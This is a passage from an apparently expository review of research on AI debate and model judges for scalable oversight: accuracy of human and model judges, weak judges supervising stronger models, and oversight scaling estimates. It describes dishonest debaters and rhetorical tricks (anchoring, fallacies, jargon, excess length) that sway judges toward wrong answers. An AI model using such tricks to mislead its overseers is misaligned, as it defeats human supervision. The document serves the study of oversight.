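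Julian Michael and colleagues had more success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). They used a hidden-passage task with skilled human debaters, who could show the judge short quotations from the text. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. But Khan and colleagues point out that the study found no benefit when language models debated. The 2022 and 2023 experiments differ in several ways, including the length of the exchange and the skill of the debaters, so it is hard to say why debate worked the second time. The quotations are a plausible reason, since extracts had already helped the judges in 2022.

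Khan and colleagues kept the hidden-passage task but had language models argue both sides, with both people and models as judges. The debaters were five models: GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1, Claude 1.3 and the open-weight Mixtral 8x7B. All but Claude 1.3 also served as judges. In the main comparison between human and model judges, GPT-4-Turbo did all the arguing, using the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each speech. Debates and consultancies both had three rounds and a 900-word limit, so neither format gave judges more to read.

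The 21 human judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions in the main test. In some sessions they read a finished transcript, and in others they could question the models between rounds. The table gives the accuracy of the human and model judges.

| Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People were more accurate than models in every column. Debate raised accuracy by 28 points for both people and models, but consultancy raised it by 18 points for people and only 6 for models. The human figure for "no help" comes from a separate experiment with 24 different questions, so the human gains over "no help" are less certain than the difference between debate and consultancy. That difference was statistically significant when people read finished transcripts (p = 0.001) and when they asked questions (p = 0.048).

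GPT-4-Turbo was the best model judge, ahead of Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo at every level of debater skill. More capable judges did better in debates, but the choice of judge made little difference in consultancies. So the 12-point gap between people and models after a debate is partly due to the models available in late 2023, and a current model might well close it.

Khan and colleagues also selected their human judges, keeping the recruits who agreed most with the others and gave the best explanations. They ignored how often each recruit was right, because nobody would have the correct answers in real supervision. This seems sensible, but the 88% accuracy comes from trained, selected and well-paid judges.

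Khan and colleagues then read all 161 cases in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. In 67% of the mistakes in debates, the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotations, often missing a passage that would have settled the question. In 25%, the judge had misread the debate or overlooked important evidence. A mistake could have several causes. The main problem in consultancies, found in 74% of mistakes, was that the judge couldn't get the decisive evidence from a consultant defending a wrong answer. If most mistakes in debates come from what is missing in the transcript, a model reading the same transcript would probably make many of them too.

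### Claims on which people already have opinions

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which most people have opinions, unlike the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. They took 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers, and recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. Mainstream views don't always lead to the right answer. For example, someone who strongly favours masks might reject one of the true claims, that home-made cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones.

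Each judge labelled a claim true or false, went through three rounds of either a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or a consultancy with one, and then gave a second verdict. The models could cite web pages, some reliable and some misleading. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, after a consultancy.

Debate helped both groups about equally. Accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% for people with mainstream views and from 62.0% to 69.0% for sceptics. The 15.2-point benefit that Rahman and colleagues emphasise for the mainstream group is the difference between their accuracy after a debate and after a consultancy, and about half of it arises because consultancy lowered their accuracy. People in this group who started out right ended up wrong about 60% of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong answer.

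The comparison between debate and consultancy is flawed because Rahman and colleagues chose the debate judges from people who had already judged consultancies. They picked 51 of the 68 for their thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning. The accuracy of those chosen was less than two points higher before the debates, so the selection gave them little initial advantage. But they may have been better than the others at following an argument, and they had practice.

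The models did about as well as people. With no special instructions, GPT-4o reached the correct verdict in 69.8% of debates and Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with only 7 billion parameters, in 70.7%, compared with 70.1% for people. The scores may be so close because the quality of the debates limited all three, so that a better judge could not have got much more out of them.

Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o personas based on the human judges, using their age, gender, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. These model judges were 78.5% accurate when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% accurate when they didn't. Rahman and colleagues see this as promising for oversight, and the accuracy is promising. But the personas were meant to make the model judge as those people would, and it was about eight points more accurate than they were.

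### Whether people and models make the same mistakes

Two judges can be equally accurate and still fail on different questions. Rahman and colleagues gave the same claims to model judges under the same protocols and compared their verdicts with those of the human judges. After debates, a model without a persona agreed with the human judge on 67.9% of claims. If both were right 70% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), so their mistakes overlap somewhat.

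If a person and the model are each wrong on 30% of claims and disagree on 32.1%, both must be wrong on about 14%. The model was therefore wrong on nearly half of the claims that the person got wrong, but on less than a quarter of those that the person got right. Some claims or debates are hard for both. Replacing the person with the model would remove more than half of the person's mistakes but add about as many new ones. Two people might not agree with each other much more often than the person and the model do, so the fair test of the model as a substitute would be to compare its agreement with a person to the agreement between two people.

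The personas raised the model's agreement with human judges after consultancies from 52.2%, barely above chance, to 64.7%. After debates, agreement was slightly lower with a persona (66.1%) than without one (67.9%).

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, provide a more direct comparison because people and models judged the same transcripts. They generated 68 debates about four short detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one side accuses the culprit and the other accuses an innocent suspect. Each side gives three speeches to recount the facts, make its case and reply to the other side. The judge sees only these six speeches and has to say which side is accusing the real culprit.

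Liu and colleagues recruited 400 people online and kept 369 after checking that they had read the debate properly. Each person judged one debate. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, judged all 68 debates. Liu and colleagues dropped their planned comparison of people with models, but they published the models' verdicts, so a rough comparison is possible.

People were right 51% of the time and the models 53%, so neither did much better than chance. Their overall accuracy was similar, but they did well on different stories.

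| Story | Side that spoke first | People | Six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our Quarterback Is Missing | Accuser of the culprit | 72% | 51% |
| The Diamond Necklace | Accuser of the culprit | 66% | 34% |
| The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy | Accuser of the innocent suspect | 51% | 71% |
| The Missing Briefcase | Accuser of the innocent suspect | 29% | 56% |

The human figures in the table cover only the 242 people whose written explanations Liu and colleagues analysed. Most of the debates also contain rhetorical manipulations, which the researchers had tested on these same six models, so the models' figures are not a neutral sample of how they judge. The same reversal appears in the four debates without manipulation. There, people were right 75% of the time on the first two stories and 32% on the other two, while the models were right in 5 of 12 verdicts on the first two and 8 of 12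 on the others.

The explanations give some idea of where people went wrong. In the story of the diamond necklace, heel marks in a carpet point to the thief, but an innocent colonel could have hidden the necklace in the large pockets of his baggy suit. Of the 34 people who relied on physical evidence, 29 got the right answer, compared with only two of the 13 who reasoned mainly about who had the opportunity. Relying on physical evidence does not always help, though, since the people who did so in the quarterback story did slightly worse than the rest.

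Liu and colleagues interpret part of the human pattern as a preference for whoever speaks first. People were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% of the time when that debater spoke second. The gap was wider in the debates without manipulation (75% and 32%). Liu and colleagues describe speaking order as balanced, but the culprit's accuser always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two. The percentages therefore compare one pair of stories with another, and people may have found the first pair easier. Separating the two explanations would require running the same stories with the order reversed.

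People chose the side that spoke first 61% of the time, while the models chose it 40% of the time. A researcher who had used these models to predict human verdicts would have got the direction of the effect wrong. Four stories are too few to support a general rule about people and models, but the result shows that judges can be equally accurate and still have opposite tendencies.

### Rating speeches instead of choosing a winner

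A judge can also rate a single speech. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models' ratings reflect the same differences in quality as people's ratings. It uses 631 speeches that IBM had collected for Project Debater, a system built to debate against people. Human experts gave 152 of the speeches, and automatic systems produced the rest. Some of these systems combined arguments that people had written, and one used GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 for how well it worked as an opening speech on its topic.

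Sternlicht and colleagues tested whether a model could replace one of these people. They took pairs of annotators who had rated at least 50 of the same speeches and measured their agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones. Then they replaced each annotator in turn with a model. Some of the 23 models agreed with the remaining person as well as the original partner had, and the open-weight Qwen-72B agreed more closely. As with GPT-4 on MT-Bench, this may only mean that the model's ratings tend to match the majority's.

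Larger models generally came closer to ranking the speeches in the same order as the average human ratings, although OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did relatively poorly. Llama-3.1-8B ranked the speeches less accurately than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B but had a better kappa, probably because it used the scale more as people do. The best model therefore depends on whether one needs human-like scores or just a human-like order.

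The strong models ranked the sources of speeches much as people did, but they gave the artificial speeches far lower scores than people did. Qwen-72B gave the human experts an average of about 4, close to what people gave them, but it gave the GPT-2 speeches about 1.5, almost two points less than people did. The gap between the experts and GPT-2 was therefore about two and a half points in Qwen-72B's scores, compared with roughly half a point in people's. Someone using Qwen-72B to measure progress in speech-writing would have put the systems in a sensible order but greatly overestimated the differences between them.

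Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that averaging over fifteen people smooths out extreme ratings, while a single model's ratings aren't averaged this way. This could explain why the human averages for individual speeches are less spread out. It is a less convincing explanation for the averages of whole sources, because averaging ratings of the same speeches doesn't change their mean. They also suggest that strong models judge more decisively and so exaggerate the difference between good and bad. This explanation fits the results better.

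### Whether they respond alike when the protocol changes

Researchers usually run debate experiments to find out which protocol works best, so it matters most that model judges lead them to the same conclusion as human judges. They did in two experiments that compared debate with consultancy, though debate's advantage was about twice as large with model judges. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, people did 10 points better after debates than after consultancies, and models did 22 points better. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, the difference was 10 points for people and 19 for Qwen2.5-7B.

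Most of the gap between human and model judges comes from consultancy. In Khan and colleagues' study, model judges were 24 points less accurate than people after consultancies and 12 points less after debates. Qwen2.5-7B was as accurate as people after debates but about 8 points less accurate after consultancies. Khan and colleagues suspect that model judges defer too readily to a consultant, and found that model judges did better with more rounds of questioning. Results from model judges therefore seem to be a poor predictor of how people cope with a single AI adviser.

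Letting the judge ask questions during a debate also affects people and models differently. Khan and colleagues found that it made no difference to people's accuracy, which surprised them because a judge can use questions to steer the debate towards whatever seems unclear. It lowered the accuracy of every model judge they tested. However, GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions in the version for models, so the decline may be due more to its questions than to how the judges read the answers.

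Combining several verdicts improves accuracy more for human judges than for model judges. When Khan and colleagues pooled human verdicts on the same question and weighted them by confidence, accuracy after debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, a majority vote over repeated runs added about four points, and using more than three votes brought no further gain. After consultancies, pooling improved human accuracy but slightly reduced the model's. This may be because different people make different mistakes, while one model tends to repeat its own. Khan and colleagues leave open how much of the human gain comes from the variety of judges and how much from differences between the debates they read.

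Better debaters helped both kinds of judge, but perhaps not to the same degree. Khan and colleagues measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other:

Expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

Across the model judges, GPT-4-Turbo had a debater rating of 141, Claude 2.1 had 79 and GPT-3.5 had −60. These ratings imply that GPT-4-Turbo would beat Claude 2.1 in 59% of debates and that Claude 2.1 would beat GPT-3.5 in 69%. Human judges were less accurate when they judged debates between copies of Claude 2.1 or between copies of GPT-3.5 than when they judged GPT-4-Turbo debates. Their accuracy was about the same with the two weaker debaters, despite the large gap in those debaters' ratings.

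Khan and colleagues infer from this that different things persuade people and models. They may be right, but the evidence is weak. It comes from 32 questions, and it measures how often people find the truth when a model debates itself, not how persuasive that model is. A direct test would have Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 debate each other with people as judges.

### When one side uses rhetorical tricks

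Debate is supposed to work because a false claim is harder to defend than a true one when an opponent can attack it. Liu and colleagues tested whether a debater could make up for a weak case with style. For each of four stories, they generated one plain debate, then rewrote one side's arguments and replies in one of four ways. The rewritten side kept returning to the facts it had presented first (anchoring), committed a logical fallacy, used legal and technical jargon, or argued at unnecessary length. They rewrote the side accusing the culprit as often as the other side, so a judge swayed by the tricks would be helped as often as misled.

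People moved towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This is half the difference between how often they chose the first speaker when the first speaker used the tricks (66.9%) and when the second speaker did (49.7%). No trick had a statistically significant effect on its own. The estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for excessive length, but each is based on fewer than 80 people, so they don't establish that any particular trick works or that one works better than another.

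In the plain debates, people chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time, slightly more than when the first speaker used tricks. So compared with a plain debate, only the second speaker seems to have gained from manipulation. Only 72 people judged plain debates, so the first speaker's apparent lack of benefit could easily be chance. Even so, the 8.6-point figure does not measure what any debater gains by switching from plain arguments to manipulative ones.

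People were also bad at noticing manipulation. They reported biased argument in 55% of the manipulated debates and 49% of the plain ones. Only 30% of those who judged a manipulated debate could identify the manipulative side. These people sided with it less often than the others did (48% against 63%), but they were no better at finding the culprit. This makes sense, because the manipulative side was right half the time, so distrusting it doesn't show which side is right. Experience with debates or detective puzzles didn't reliably help either.

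The models seem to have been much more susceptible, but the comparison is biased against them by how the debates were selected. The models chose the first speaker in 65% of verdicts when the first speaker used tricks and in 15% when the second speaker did, a shift of 25 points by the same calculation. Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it had moved at least one of the six models towards the manipulated side and none away from it, and otherwise generated a new one. Any set of debates selected this way would make these models look easily swayed.

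The selection also affects how to read the human result. The 8.6 points describe manipulations that had already worked on some model, and untested ones might have less effect. A debater trained to win might have more, since nobody optimised these speeches against human judges. The debates that moved models also moved people, but this doesn't show that a model can screen for text that sways people, because Liu and colleagues didn't show people any of the rejected debates.

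### Confidence

If human judges know when they are unsure, a supervisor can act on their confident verdicts and send the rest for further checking. When Khan and colleagues kept only the verdicts in which people were at least 75% confident after reading a finished debate, 65% of the questions remained and accuracy on them was 94%. People tended to be less confident than their accuracy justified, but GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident on the same transcripts. Using it in place of human judges would have made this filtering look less effective than it was.

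Other groups of people have been much worse calibrated. After the COVID-19 debates, people were overconfident, especially when they claimed to be more than 80% sure. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. It was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Always answering "50%" would score 0.25, so people did only slightly better than that after debates and did worse after consultancies. In the detective debates, the most confident people were right less than half the time. Good calibration therefore seems specific to Khan and colleagues' trained judges, or to tasks with checked quotations, rather than typical of people in general.

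### What human judgments can serve as a standard for

Human judgments are by definition the right standard for some questions, such as whether an argument persuades people, whether people like a speech, or how often a human supervisor would approve a wrong answer under some protocol. A model judge that is more accurate than people is less useful for answering these questions. For example, a prediction based on GPT-4o with a persona would have overestimated how well people did after a COVID-19 debate by about eight points.

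The comparison also depends on which people are judging. Accuracy after debates was 88% for Khan and colleagues' trained judges, 70% for people judging COVID-19 claims and 51% for people judging detective stories. The tasks differ too much to say how much of this variation is due to training. But with accuracy varying this much, calling a judge "human-level" is useful only if one also says which people it is being compared with, what they were judging and how much help they had.

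Human verdicts are a poor standard for truth when the people giving them don't know the answer. In the COVID-19 debates, people were right only 70.1% of the time, so a judge that was always right would have agreed with them on 70.1% of the debates. The model without a persona agreed with them on 67.9%, even though it was wrong on roughly three claims in ten. Ranking judges by their agreement with people would therefore put this model only about two points below a perfect judge. In the detective debates, a perfect judge would have agreed with people about half the time, as would a judge that guessed at random. Researchers should use an independent answer key where one exists, and use agreement with people to study how people judge.

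A model's agreement with human ratings on one kind of text is also weaker evidence that it will agree with people on another. Sternlicht and colleagues chose five of the models that best matched the human ranking of the older speeches and had them rate new ones by GPT-4.1. All five rated GPT-4.1's speeches above those of the human experts. Some of the five came from other companies, so a bias of GPT-4.1 toward its own work can't fully explain the result. But no person had rated the new speeches, and the same kind of judge had already rated GPT-2's speeches far lower than people did. The models' preference is a reasonable prediction of what people would say, and a few dozen human ratings of the new speeches would be enough for a first check.

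The same approach would work for debate. Researchers could use model judges to narrow a long list of protocols, then have people judge the most promising ones on a subset of the same transcripts. Several people would need to judge each transcript, so that researchers could see whether the model disagrees with people more than they disagree with each other.

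## Judges weaker and stronger than the models they judge

A person supervising a very capable AI would know less than the AI. To imitate this, debate researchers usually pick a judge weaker than the debaters. "Weaker" can mean that the judge is less accurate when it answers the questions alone, has less information, or is less capable across many kinds of task.

A judge can be weaker in one of these senses and not in another. When Gemini 1.5 Pro judges two copies of itself arguing about an article that only the copies can read, it has less information than they do but the same general ability. A small model might be worse than a large one at most things but more accurate on the subject under debate. So a result for "a weak judge" is hard to interpret without knowing what the judge lacked.

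### Knowing the answer and judging the debate

A judge's accuracy after a debate depends on both what it already knew and how well it weighed the arguments. For example, on 100 questions with two options each, a judge that knows 90 of the answers, ignores the debates and guesses on the other ten would score about 95%. A judge that knows none of the answers but recognises the better argument 80% of the time would score 80%.

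The judge that ignores the debates has the higher score. But of the ten questions it doesn't know the answer to, it gets only five right, while the judge that listens would get eight. Questions like these matter most to someone supervising an AI that knows more than they do.

The difference between the judges appears when they also answer the questions directly, without a debate. The knowledgeable judge scores 95% either way, while the other goes from 50% to 80% with a debate. The gain isn't a perfect measure of judging skill either, because a judge that starts at 95% can gain at most five points, however well it follows an argument. It can also lose accuracy if it abandons a correct answer after a persuasive speech. It therefore helps to see the judge's accuracy both alone and after the debate, on the same questions.

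### Four judges of the same debates

Kenton and colleagues ran the main controlled comparison of weaker and stronger judges. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and the judges were Gemma 7B (a small open-weight Google model), GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Gemma was the worst judge overall, GPT-3.5 and Pro 1.0 were about level, and Pro 1.5 was the best, which roughly matches their general ability.

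In three of the nine tasks, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. These tasks used the QuALITY stories, questions about Wikipedia articles, and a version of GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, with an expert's explanation as the hidden text. Five tasks were text-only and had nothing hidden: GPQA without the explanation, exam questions from MMLU, questions from TruthfulQA that invite common misconceptions, logic problems from PrOntoQA, and school mathematics problems with short programs as the answers. The ninth task, MMMU, used images as well as text, and only Pro 1.5 could judge it.

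The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when answering alone.

| Judge | Tasks with a hidden text | Text-only tasks with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better with debate | Worse with debate |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

When the text was hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except Gemma, as might be expected, since the debaters had information the judge needed. But all four judges, including Gemma, did better when they read the text themselves than when they judged a debate about it.

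Results are mixed on the text-only tasks, which are closer to the problem that debate is meant to solve. Kenton and colleagues think Gemma was too weak to learn much from the debates. They also set aside Pro 1.5 because it is the same model as the debaters, so there is no capability gap between them. That leaves GPT-3.5 and Pro 1.0 as the informative judges, and from their results Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate has a small benefit or none.

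This reading is plausible, but it leaves out the two judges that debate made worse. "Too weak" is also an explanation after the fact, and nobody could have used it to predict which judges would benefit. The contrast between GPT-3.5 and Pro 1.0 means little, because the two models are about equally able and p-values of 0.037 and 0.1 are not far apart. Debate probably helped both a little or helped neither.

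The result for Pro 1.5 is easier to explain. The model got about 84% of the text-only questions right without help, and the debaters knew nothing that it didn't. The debate added a speech for the wrong answer, written by a model as capable as the judge. On the image task, where the judge and debaters were also the same model, debate and direct answering did not differ significantly (p = 0.11).

Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judges' lack of training on debates is partly to blame. If so, these comparisons underestimate how well a weak judge could do with some training. The researchers tried changing the prompt, but having the judge reason in writing did not help, and giving it six worked examples made no significant difference.

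They also read 24 debates in which Pro 1.5, the best judge, had picked the wrong answer. Of the 12 from the logic task, 11 went wrong because the judge made a logical error. Often the debater defending the correct answer had already pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge didn't use this. The causes were more varied in the 12 from TruthfulQA. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater exploited the ambiguity. In two more, the dishonest debater got the judge to focus on only part of the question.

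Khan and colleagues, by contrast, found that when people judged debates about hidden stories, most mistakes came from poorly chosen quotations. A better judge can't do much about evidence missing from the transcript but can recognize a flaw that one debater has already explained, so judging ability probably matters more for reasoning tasks than for hidden-passage tasks. Twenty-four debates are too few to be sure.

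### When the stronger model chooses its side

In the comparisons above, the researchers assigned the sides. Kenton and colleagues also studied open consultancy and open debate, in which the stronger model defends the answer it prefers. That answer was correct on 88% of the questions with a hidden text, 84% of the text-only ones and 71% of those with images.

In open consultancy, the judge was about as likely to accept the consultant's answer when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, the judge rejected more of the wrong answers but also more of the right ones. On tasks with a hidden text, judges were more accurate overall in open consultancy. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate in both, while the weaker judges were less accurate in open debate.

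A judge's overall accuracy can hide what matters for training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stronger model prefers the correct answer on 84 of 100 questions. In open consultancy, the judge accepts 90% of the model's right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. In open debate, the judge accepts 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judge's accuracy | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
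|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open consultancy | 75.6 | 14.4 | 77% | 16% |
| Open debate | 67.2 | 8.0 | 75% | 11% |

The consultancy judge is slightly more accurate, but its approval is no evidence that an answer is correct, because 16% of all the model's answers were wrong and so were 16% of those the judge accepted. A developer who rewarded the model for accepted answers would reward wrong answers at the same rate as correct ones. The debate judge rejects many correct answers, but it is more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one. This is why Kenton and colleagues consider open debate the safer source of rewards, even where its accuracy is no higher.

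Judges were also worse at rejecting wrong answers that the consultant had chosen than ones it had been told to defend. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a strong model tends to choose wrong answers on the hardest questions, where a weak judge is least likely to notice the mistake. Assigned consultancy spreads wrong answers across easy and hard questions, so it may overestimate how well a weak judge would catch the mistakes a capable model actually makes.

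### Changing the strength of the judge and of the debaters

Kenton and colleagues tested whether better debaters help the judge by having models of different strength debate each other for a single round. The debaters were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Pro 1.0 and two versions of Pro 1.5, one of which used the best of four drafts. All were more persuasive when defending the correct answer. When a text was hidden from the judge, stronger debaters made the judge somewhat more accurate. On the text-only tasks, the debaters differed less in persuasiveness and their strength had little effect on the judge, perhaps because the judge could rely on its own knowledge.

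Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) varied both the judge and the debaters more widely in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They used 13 models, from Llama 3.2 3B to a version of GPT-4o, and took 20 questions from each of TruthfulQA, QuALITY, PrOntoQA and the Wikipedia collection. The debates had three rounds, and the judge could not see the source texts.

Engels and colleagues treat each debate as a game between the judge, which wins by picking the correct answer, and the debater model, which wins if the judge picks the wrong one. Every model gets one Elo rating as a judge and another as a debater. The difference between the judge's rating and the debaters' predicts how often the judge is right, by the same formula that Khan and colleagues used to compare debaters. A judge with the same rating as the debaters should be right 50% of the time, as it would be by flipping a coin. A judge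 rated 100 points above them should be right 64% of the time, and one rated 241 points above them 80% of the time. Engels and colleagues record how often each judge is right with each debater model, then choose the ratings that make those results most probable.

They then compare these ratings with a measure of general ability, the models' scores on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' replies. They expect a rating to be flat for models too weak to play, to rise in a straight line over some middle range, and to level off once further ability brings no advantage. In the middle range:

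rating in the game = starting rating + slope × (general ability − minimum ability needed)

The fitted curve includes the flat parts only if they improve the fit enough to outweigh a statistical penalty for extra parameters. The main result is the slope, which shows how much a more capable model gains in each role.

On TruthfulQA, QuALITY and PrOntoQA, the judge's rating rose with general ability, so the choice of judge mattered a good deal. On the Wikipedia questions, the judge's rating was mostly flat. The debater's rating changed little in any of the four collections, so the choice of debaters hardly mattered. Engels and colleagues find this promising for oversight, since a good judge might remain effective even when the debaters are extremely persuasive.

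The flat line for debaters offers limited reassurance because it doesn't show what would happen if a strong model defended a false answer against a weaker opponent. Debaters argue for both answers, so a more capable debater model also makes a stronger case for the truth, and the paper describes the flat line as an expected result of this. The line for judges may rise because a more capable judge is more likely to know the answer already. Ratings fitted to verdicts after the debate can't separate this knowledge from skill at judging. With only 20 questions per collection, a judge that happened to know three or four more of the answers would have looked noticeably better.

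Engels and colleagues also estimate how well oversight would work if a trusted model supervised a slightly stronger one, which then supervised a stronger one still. When the final model is 400 Arena points above the first judge, they put the chance of success at 51.7% for debate and at 13.5% or less for the other oversight games they studied. But a judge picking at random in a single debate would succeed half the time, while random play in the other games almost never succeeds. The 51.7% is therefore best read as a prediction that debate would barely beat chance at that gap. It is also an extrapolation, because the 13 models span only 274 Arena points.

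### Hard pairs with known answers

Debates are expensive to generate and vary in quality. A simpler way to compare judges is to give them two finished answers, one right and one wrong. For *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) wanted pairs that would be hard to tell apart, so they had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept the questions it answered correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. They reasoned that a model that only sometimes answers a question correctly would also struggle to tell its good answers from its bad ones. Because one model wrote both answers in a pair, the judge can't rely on differences in style between models.

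The result was 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on programming. Each judge evaluated every pair in both orders. It scored a point if it chose the correct answer both times, or chose it once and declared a tie the other time.

GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a simple prompt and 56.6% when prompted to work out its own answer first. Tan and colleagues describe this as little better than random guessing. That slightly understates GPT-4o's performance, because a judge that flipped a coin each time would pick the correct answer in both orders on only 25% of pairs. A score of 50% could come from a judge that picks correctly in both orders on half the pairs and changes its choice with the order on the rest.

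Models trained to reason at length did much better. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75.4%, and o3-mini scored 70.6%, 76.6% and 80.9% at its low, medium and high reasoning settings. More reasoning made o3-mini a better judge, though written reasoning hadn't helped the older models that Kenton and colleagues tested. This may be due to the different tasks as well as the age of the models. A judge comparing two finished answers has to find the mistake itself, while a judge of a debate can often use a stronger debater's reasoning.

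These scores are now out of date. In 2026, Norman and colleagues reported JudgeBench kappas that correspond to about 94% correct for Claude Opus 4.6, 92% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 80% for GPT-5.4. Their scoring seems to have been more lenient than the earlier scoring, since GPT-4o got 67% under it. But the order of the answers hardly affected Opus 4.6, so stricter scoring would barely lower its result.

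GPT-4o wrote the answers in JudgeBench, so a 2026 judge is comparing the work of a much weaker model. Opus 4.6's score of 94% shows that it can find GPT-4o's mistakes, but is much weaker evidence that it could find its own. Tan and colleagues had some evidence that this is harder. They built a second set of 270 pairs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the writer. Claude's accuracy as a judge was 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs and only 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o, which was weaker than Claude on the first set, was the best judge on the second, with 53.9%. The method selects questions on which the writer is unreliable, so the writer is bound to find them hard to judge, but these are also the questions on which a model most needs an outside check.

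### Whether a stronger judge is always better

Most of the evidence suggests that stronger models make better judges. More capable models were more accurate in debates run by Kenton and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues, and earned higher ratings in most of Engels and colleagues' tests. On JudgeBench, larger models generally beat smaller ones from the same company. For example, Llama 3.1 scored 40.9% with 8 billion parameters, 52.3% with 70 billion and 56.9% with 405 billion.

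Models that are better at a task also tend to be better at judging it, but the two abilities are only loosely related. Tan and colleagues asked four models both to solve the JudgeBench questions and to judge the pairs of answers.

| Model | Solving, all questions | Judging, all pairs | Solving, programming | Judging, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
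| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

Overall, the models' scores for solving problems and for judging answers are close. In programming, though, all four models were much better at writing a correct solution than at recognising one. In mathematics, GPT-4o was better at judging: it solved 58.9% of the problems but judged 75.0% of the pairs correctly. The exact gaps in programming aren't reliable, because there are only 42 pairs and the strict scoring lowers the figures for judging. Still, choosing a judge by its programming score would have been a mistake here, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88% of the problems but judged the pairs less accurately than o1-mini, which got 78.6% of them right.

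Small models with the right training can also perform comparably to much larger ones. A reward model is trained to give an answer a numerical score, usually to help train other models. The company Skywork built one from Llama 3.1 8B that scored 62.3% on JudgeBench, compared with 40.9% for the ordinary version of the same model. A larger reward model, built on Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, scored 64.3%, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Tan and colleagues conclude that a developer could train a specialised weak model to judge a stronger one.

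The scoring gives reward models an advantage, though. They score each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't affect them, and a reward model that assigned scores at random would get 50%, compared with 25% for a prompted judge choosing at random. Some of the gain from 40.9% to 62.3% may therefore come from consistency rather than better understanding of the answers. Consistency is useful, but it would not help a judge follow an argument beyond its ability.

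It is often unclear which of the strongest current models is the better judge. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of how well models use software tools, had three judges grade the same 1,000 tasks. The average pass rate was 65.4% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 63.9% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 62.3% with GPT-5.4. The ranking of the tested models stayed broadly the same, but Claude Opus 4.7 came second, fifth or third depending on the judge. Any of these judges would therefore be adequate for separating strong models from weak ones, but one judge alone would not be enough to determine which of several leading models is best.

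The direction of a judge's errors can matter more than their number. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 as its judge, although Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with legal experts slightly more, with a kappa of 0.726 against 0.715. Gemini wrongly failed items about three times as often as it wrongly passed them, while GPT-5.4's errors were nearly balanced, at 1.3 to 1. GPT-5.4 passed 66.3% of items, close to the experts' 67.7%. An answer passes this benchmark only if it passes every item on a list, so one wrongly failed item fails the whole answer. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of good items, independently of each other, a perfect answer with ten items passes about 60% of the time.

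A judge can also be strong on most of a subject and weak on part of it. *PLawBench* (2026) compares model judges' scores with experts' scores for work on practical legal problems. In two of three comparisons, the correlations with the experts' scores were nearly identical for GPT-5.1 (0.814 and 0.710) and Gemini 3 Pro (0.809 and 0.715). The third showed a large gap that the first two did not suggest, with a correlation of 0.469 for GPT-5.1 and 0.861 for Gemini.

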